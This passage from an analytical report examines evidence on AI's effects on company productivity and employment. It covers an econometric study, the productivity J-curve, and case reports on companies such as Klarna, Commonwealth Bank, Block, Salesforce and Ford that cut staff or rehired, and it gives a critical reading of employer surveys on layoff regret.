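Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to separate the effect of AI on productivity from the possibility that successful companies adopt more AI. They used data on more than 12,000 companies outside finance in the European Union and the US, and predicted each European company's AI use from the adoption rate among similar American companies. An Italian manufacturer's success can't have changed how many American manufacturers use AI, so its predicted AI use doesn't reflect that success. They estimated that AI gave companies a one-time increase of 4% in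 output per worker without reducing employment.

The method fails if something else, such as better industrial machinery, both led American companies to adopt AI and raised productivity in similar European companies. Companies also publish their accounts with a delay, so a paper from January 2026 can't cover the coding agents that spread that year.

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment, software or other capital. The company has to pay for that capital. If a worker produces €80,000 a year, a 4% gain is worth €3,200. If the added capital costs €2,000 a year per worker, the company keeps €1,200. The gains were concentrated in medium and large companies, and were larger where companies also invested in software, data or training. The American finance chiefs' answers had implied that little of their gain came from extra capital,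 which would make it cheaper.

*Mind the Gap*, a study of AI adoption in Europe and the US, found a similar association across industries, with productivity growing faster in recent years in those that used more AI. The study doesn't establish that AI was the cause, because industries such as software were quick to adopt AI and had other reasons to grow.

### Returns that arrive late

Small gains now could still be followed by large ones later. The economic historian Paul David described the classic case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of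 work.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why productivity can appear to fall at first when a company adopts a new technology. Staff spend time on training, cleaning up data and redesigning their work. The accounts record that time as a cost, but mostly don't record the improved organization as an asset. Suppose a company diverts 6% of its staff to such work for two years, and its output falls by 6% in each. If output is then 4% higher than it would have been otherwise, the company needs three more years to recover what it lost, and a study that ended after the second year would show only the losses.

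This is a good reason not to judge an AI program on its first year. But the delay comes from reorganizing work, so it doesn't explain disappointing results at a company that has only bought tokens. AI also changes faster than electric motors did, so a company that spends two years building procedures around one model's weaknesses may find that the next model doesn't have them.

### What gains of this size would justify

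A company could reasonably make modest AI purchases without a trial of its own, whatever its rivals were doing. In the drafting example, if the employee costs $100,000 a year, the final gain of 1.5% is worth about $1,500, five times what a typical American company spends on AI per employee. For a developer, a coding agent at $3,000 a year needs a gain of about 1% to cover its cost. Even if four fifths of the 24% increase at Microsoft had no value to customers, the remaining 5% would cover that cost several times over.

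The evidence for heavy purchases is much weaker. The heaviest buyers need a 30% gain, which is as large as the entire increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues found from all three generations of tools. Most developers in their sample probably spent far less than those buyers, so the study doesn't show what the extra money would add. Some engineers may well earn back the extra spending with the models of late 2026, but a company can only find out by measuring its own finished work at different levels of spending. A company that spends this much without measuring the results is relying on faith in the technology or on the example of its rivals.

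To cut staff, a company needs a productivity gain across all the work those people did, not just the part that AI speeds up. In the drafting example, 16 employees each save 2.5 hours a week, which adds up to 40 hours, or one full-time job. But those hours are spread across 16 people, so the company can cut the job only if it can rearrange their work.

Customer support is a more favorable case because the number of customers with problems limits the amount of work. If agents resolve 15% more problems an hour, 87 of them can do the work of 100. A support center with high turnover can get down to 87 without dismissing anyone, and it can stop shrinking earlier if quality drops. Keeping the best agents matters most because the AI assistant learned from them.

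Software companies have more reason to be cautious about cutting staff, because the people who review and approve code are often the bottleneck. In the formula above, even with unlimited code, cutting human effort at the later stages by a tenth halves the gain in output, from 26% to 13%.

If a company dismisses a fifth of its staff, the remaining employees must produce 25% more to keep output the same. The 4% productivity gain that Aldasoro and colleagues found would allow a cut of just under 4%, and the companies in their study didn't reduce employment at all. Newer models may allow larger cuts in some departments. A company can check this before cutting jobs by running the system alongside its existing staff and measuring how much finished work they no longer have to do.

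## Case reports: companies that cut jobs for AI and what followed

Companies rarely publish trials showing that AI could do the work of the people they dismissed. But a few have said enough publicly for readers to compare what the companies expected with what happened.

### Klarna and the work of 700 agents

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. The company also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that it settled their questions in under two minutes, down from 11.

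Klarna's figures are better evidence than most companies offer, because they describe a system already in use. But Klarna produced them itself while preparing to go public. The assistant probably took the easiest questions, so two thirds of the chats may have been much less than two thirds of the work. Outside contractors employed most of the agents, so the 700 weren't Klarna's own staff. The company's own workforce fell from 5,500 to 3,400, according to Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), largely because Klarna stopped replacing people who left.

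In 2025 Klarna began recruiting human agents again. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged to Bloomberg that the company had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. Careerminds writes that customer satisfaction fell sharply and that Siemiatkowski started rehiring for the lost roles. A Klarna spokesperson gave a much milder account in *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026), saying the company had directly hired a "small number" of highly skilled people for complex and sensitive cases.

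Klarna seems to have only partly reversed its replacement of people with AI, though it is often cited as proof that such replacement fails. In late 2025, months after the recruiting began, the company estimated that its AI assistant did the work of 853 agents, up from 700. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the change has lasted, and Klarna's mistake was to give AI the last and hardest part of the work.

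Klarna moved early, so it probably wasn't copying a competitor, but other companies may have copied Klarna. The 700 figure was precise and easy to repeat, and Siemiatkowski's admission came more than a year later. Any company that followed Klarna in 2024 was therefore acting on an announcement without long-term results, which is how an informational cascade starts.

### Commonwealth Bank and the calls that kept coming

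In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer phone calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. That is about 44 calls a week for each job cut, or nine per working day. This reduction didn't justify cutting 45 people unless the calls were very long or the system also did other work.

The Finance Sector Union disputed even that figure. It said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologized and admitted it had been wrong to treat the jobs as redundant. The employees could stay in their roles.

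This is the clearest reversal among the cases here, because the employer admitted the error within weeks and offered the workers their jobs back. But the 45 jobs were less than 0.1% of the bank's workforce, so the case provides little evidence about the rest of its AI program. The reversal also depended on a union that knew what was happening to call volumes and could force the bank to respond. Another employer might have covered the shortfall with overtime without outsiders ever hearing of it.

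### Block's bet on a company half the size

Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced in February 2026 that the company would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. He wrote that the business was doing well, and that AI tools combined with smaller, flatter teams had changed how a company could be run. He predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year, and said he would rather act now than be forced to later.

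To keep output the same with 6,000 people, each remaining Block employee has to produce about two thirds more. Microsoft engineers who adopted coding agents merged 24% more pull requests, and that gain covers only one part of one kind of job. Block could still manage if it dropped some of its work or had too many employees before the cuts. Overstaffing is plausible, since Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and more than 12,000 four years later.

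Dorsey thought other companies were late, so he wasn't following them. His reasoning was closer to that of a company in a race, which moves early because it expects its rivals to move soon. But that expectation isn't evidence that the tools can do the work, and his announcement contained no trial results.

Block's shares jumped, although the average share-price response to AI-attributed layoffs is close to zero. The company published its quarterly results at the same time, so the layoffs may not explain the whole jump. Higher profits over the next few quarters wouldn't prove the decision right, because slower product development or weaker fraud checks could take years to affect profits.

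With three months left in the year covered by Dorsey's forecast about other companies, most have made no cuts comparable to Block's. In McKinsey's survey from May and June, only 14% of respondents said AI had reduced their organization's headcount at all over the past year. American employers had attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI by the end of November, including roughly 4,000 at Block.

### Salesforce and Meta

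Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, gives the most plausible account of AI replacing many jobs. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because its AI product, Agentforce, was answering customers. According to Benioff, AI and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with similar customer satisfaction. AI's half of the conversations is roughly in line with the 44% cut in jobs, but AI probably did less than half the work, since a system like this passes the hard cases to people.

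Salesforce also eliminated some of the 4,000 posts without layoffs. It said that it had stopped filling support vacancies and had moved hundreds of employees into other work, such as sales. This makes the change easier to sustain, because the company can move some of those people back if the AI performs worse than expected. But Benioff was also advertising Agentforce, which Salesforce sells to other companies, and a chief executive who worries about falling behind is a likely buyer.

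Many companies that want to do the same have nothing comparable in place. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* describes weekly conversations with clients whose chief executive has decided to replace 20% of the staff with AI. Nine times out of ten, the client has no mature system ready and hasn't started on one. Forrester concludes that the motive for most such layoffs is financial. Overconfidence or fear of rivals could equally explain some of them, since either could also lead a company to decide on layoffs before it has the software. The nine-in-ten figure is probably too high for companies in general, because those with a working system have less reason to ask Forrester how to replace people.

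Meta cut jobs in 2026 while spending heavily on AI, and it reportedly halted a second round. Companies can cut jobs to fund AI that does none of the work those employees did, so Meta's layoffs aren't evidence that AI replaced anyone. Competition with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may still have contributed to the cuts, because matching their investment in AI models takes money that could otherwise go to salaries. The reason for the halt is also unclear. Meta may have found that it needed the people, saved enough already, or worried that its best engineers would leave.

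### Companies that kept or added staff

After its AI produced disappointing results, Ford hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers over three years to find faults before parts reached the factory floor, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly believed that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to ensure quality.

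According to *Removed by a Forecast*, by rawveg, the engineers rebuilt the data that fed the AI, reviewed designs every week and trained junior staff, but did not replace the AI. Ford also added 203 inspectors at its Kentucky truck plant for the 2026 Expedition. Jim Farley, the chief executive, put the savings on warranty and recall costs at "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. If the 350 engineers cost $200,000 each per year, or $70 million in total, they would pay for themselves even if they accounted for only part of those savings.

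News stories don't show that Ford had dismissed the engineers because of AI, though they often list it among the companies that reversed AI layoffs. Ford promoted some of the engineers from within, and others came from suppliers. The case is better evidence that AI can require more expert staff than a company expects.

Other companies set out to keep their staff. Tripadvisor gave routine customer questions to AI so that its support teams could concentrate on complex ones, according to Careerminds. Managers at Hologic, a medical equipment maker, call large layoffs a "failure of leadership" and prefer to move people between jobs or use temporary labor in downturns, SHRM reports. The syrup maker Torani has gone 103 years without a layoff, Stan (2026) notes in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. Most of that record predates AI, so it reflects a general policy. None of these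 examples includes figures showing that the company earned more than it would have by cutting jobs.

A hiring freeze is a middle step between keeping staff and cutting them. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lutke, told teams to show that AI couldn't do a job before they asked for a new employee, HR Dive reported. Micha Kaufman, who runs the freelance marketplace Fiverr, argued that hiring made no sense until the company had learned to do more with its existing staff. His argument is close to the theoretical case for waiting. The design company Canva took the less reversible step of cutting 10 technical writers, nine months after telling them to use AI wherever possible.

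### Do leaders say they were following competitors?

None of the companies above said it cut jobs because of a rival's AI program. But in Orgvue's *92% of organizations have invested in AI* (2026), an anonymous survey of senior leaders at medium and large organizations, 57% said they had deployed AI mainly because their competitors had. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software and runs the survey every year.

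This result is closer to a measure of FOMO than IBM's 64%, because it is specific to AI and concerns the main reason. But the press release words it in two ways. The summary leaves out "main", and the text combines following competitors with a claim that projects failed because they were rushed. Leaders who agreed with one part may have disagreed with the other. In the same survey, only 23% named being left behind as a fear. The release also dates the 2026 survey to early 2025, so Orgvue evidently didn't check the release closely.

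Following competitors counts as FOMO only if nobody estimated a return. Orgvue's *Unintentional decision-making sets up AI deployments to fail* (2026) offers some evidence that leaders decide without such estimates. In its survey, 89% of senior leaders admitted relying on instinct for key decisions, and only a third consistently used data. But a leader can use both, and the question covered key decisions in general, not only those about AI. Some of the pressure comes from inside the company. More than half of Gartner's large clients had received a savings target to meet through AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). Such a target can lead a manager to cut jobs whatever competitors are doing.

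### Surveys of regret and rehiring

The widely quoted claim that half of employers regret their AI layoffs goes back at least to Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025). Later surveys asked about rehiring, including those by Careerminds, which helps dismissed staff find work, and by the staffing firm Robert Half (*The AI hiring paradox*). SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees, surveyed workers instead of managers. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecasts rehires but doesn't count them.

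| Sponsor | Who answered | Result | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue | 1,163 senior leaders in eight countries and territories, early 2025 | 55% made wrong decisions about redundancies | Leaders who had cut jobs because of AI |
| Careerminds | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs, February 2026 | 35.6% rehired for more than half of the roles | Companies with AI-led layoffs |
| Robert Half | Over 2,000 US hiring managers, April 2026 | 32% restored the same or similar roles | Managers whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI |
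| SHL | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK, June–July 2026 | 16% had been replaced by AI and asked back (19% in the US) | All workers surveyed |
| Forrester | Nobody; this is a forecast | Half will be quietly reversed | AI-attributed layoffs |

"Half regret it" and "one in five asked back" are therefore percentages of different groups. Orgvue's 55% is a share of the 39% of leaders who had made AI-related redundancies, or about 21% of all leaders surveyed. SHL's 19% is a share of all American respondents, including those who never lost a job. Hong's headline presents it as the share of workers replaced by AI who were asked back, which is a different and probably much larger number.

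Suppose 100 companies have 1,000 employees each. Thirty-nine of them each lay off 10 people because of AI, and 21 of those companies later regret it and each ask five people back. More than half of the companies that made cuts regret them, and 27% of the laid-off workers are asked back, but those 105 people are only about 0.1% of the 100,000 employees.

SHL's American figure is too large to take literally. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19% would be about 30 million people. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced AI layoffs since May 2023, and it isn't plausible that more than 99% of AI layoffs went unannounced. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced, or may have answered carelessly. SmarterArticles points out that the answers are self-reported and cover invitations to return, not completed rehires.

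The survey may be more useful for what workers would want in order to return. Among those asked back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees about job security and 40% wanted to know how AI would be used in their role. Only 8% would refuse to return under any circumstances. But these answers are also doubtful if respondents misunderstood whether they had been replaced.

Regret is just as hard to measure. In the Careerminds survey, only 8.4% of HR professionals would repeat their AI-led restructuring unchanged, which the firm presents as nine in ten companies rethinking their layoffs. But 50.3% would make only selective changes, such as choosing different roles to cut. AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems according to 21.4%, so at least 13% of respondents reported this result and would still have done something differently.

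The same survey suggests that many reversals wipe out the savings. About 31% of organizations said that bringing roles back cost more than the cuts had saved, 42% broke even and 27% came out ahead. Careerminds writes that 75% found that the redundancies "cost more than they saved", but more than half of that group broke even. The question was about the cost of rehiring, so the answers don't show whether cuts that companies never reversed paid off.

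Robert Half reports on its website that three in ten employers had cut positions after adopting AI and later restored them, while Hong gives the 32% as a share of managers whose organizations had made such cuts. If both figures come from the same answers, more than nine in ten employers must have cut jobs because of AI. That is very unlikely, so Hong's narrower description is more believable. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in a separate Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% had reduced headcount because of AI, even though customer service is one of the easiest areas to automate.

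Agreement between these surveys can also be misleading. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* cites Forrester as saying that 55% of employers regret their AI layoffs. Orgvue had published the same figure months earlier, so the two may be a single finding. TechSpot's subheading says studies find up to 50% of companies rehiring or expressing regret, but the only 50% figures in the article are forecasts by Forrester and Gartner. All of the surveys' sponsors sell something that employers might buy to avoid or repair a bad layoff.

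### What a rehire reveals

The cases that reach the press aren't a fair sample. Suppose 100 companies cut jobs for AI and 30 later reverse the cuts. If reporters learn of half the reversals and a tenth of the successes, they can report 15 failures and seven successes. A reader would think about two thirds of the cuts had failed, when the true share was 30%.

Some reversals go unreported too. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that companies may rehire quietly because shareholders liked the original cuts. A company can also refill a role under a different job title, through a contractor or abroad. News stories therefore can't show whether most AI-related cuts succeed, and it isn't clear whether they make the cuts look more or less successful than they are.

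Companies' annual reports cover both failures and successes, but they rarely mention AI as a cause of restructuring. Orgvue's *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026) found that AI contributed to fewer than 10% of these companies' restructurings. TechIntelPro reports that economic conditions and restructuring accounted for most redundancies in another Orgvue survey. If a company cut jobs because of weak sales and blamed AI, rehiring when sales recover is not evidence of how well the AI worked. Among managers who had restored roles that AI was supposed to replace, 39% told Robert Half that rising business demand was a reason, and 40% cited knowledge of the organization that AI lacked.

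The cost of rehiring depends on who gets the job. Gartner forecasts that by 2029 companies will need to rehire 30% of the employees they laid off because of AI, often at a significantly higher cost (Tilo, 2026, *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*). Forrester expects jobs to return offshore or at lower wages. Both could happen, since experts whom a company urgently needs can ask for higher pay, while the company can move standard work to a country with lower wages.

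If a company cuts a job that costs $100,000 a year and refills it six months later, it saves $50,000 in salary. After paying $40,000 in severance and recruitment costs, it is $10,000 ahead. If the returning employee costs 20% more, the extra $20,000 a year wipes out that gain within six months, and the company loses money from then on. If someone abroad does the work for $40,000 a year instead, the company saves $60,000 a year, so the layoff can raise profits even if the AI fails completely.

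Even a permanent layoff can lose money at first. Companies spend $1.27 for every $1 they save from layoffs, according to Orgvue data cited in Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). The costs include severance and unemployment insurance, which are mostly one-off, while the salary savings continue. If the ratio describes the first year, a company that saves $100,000 a year is $27,000 behind after one year and $73,000 ahead after two, provided it doesn't have to hire anyone to do the work.
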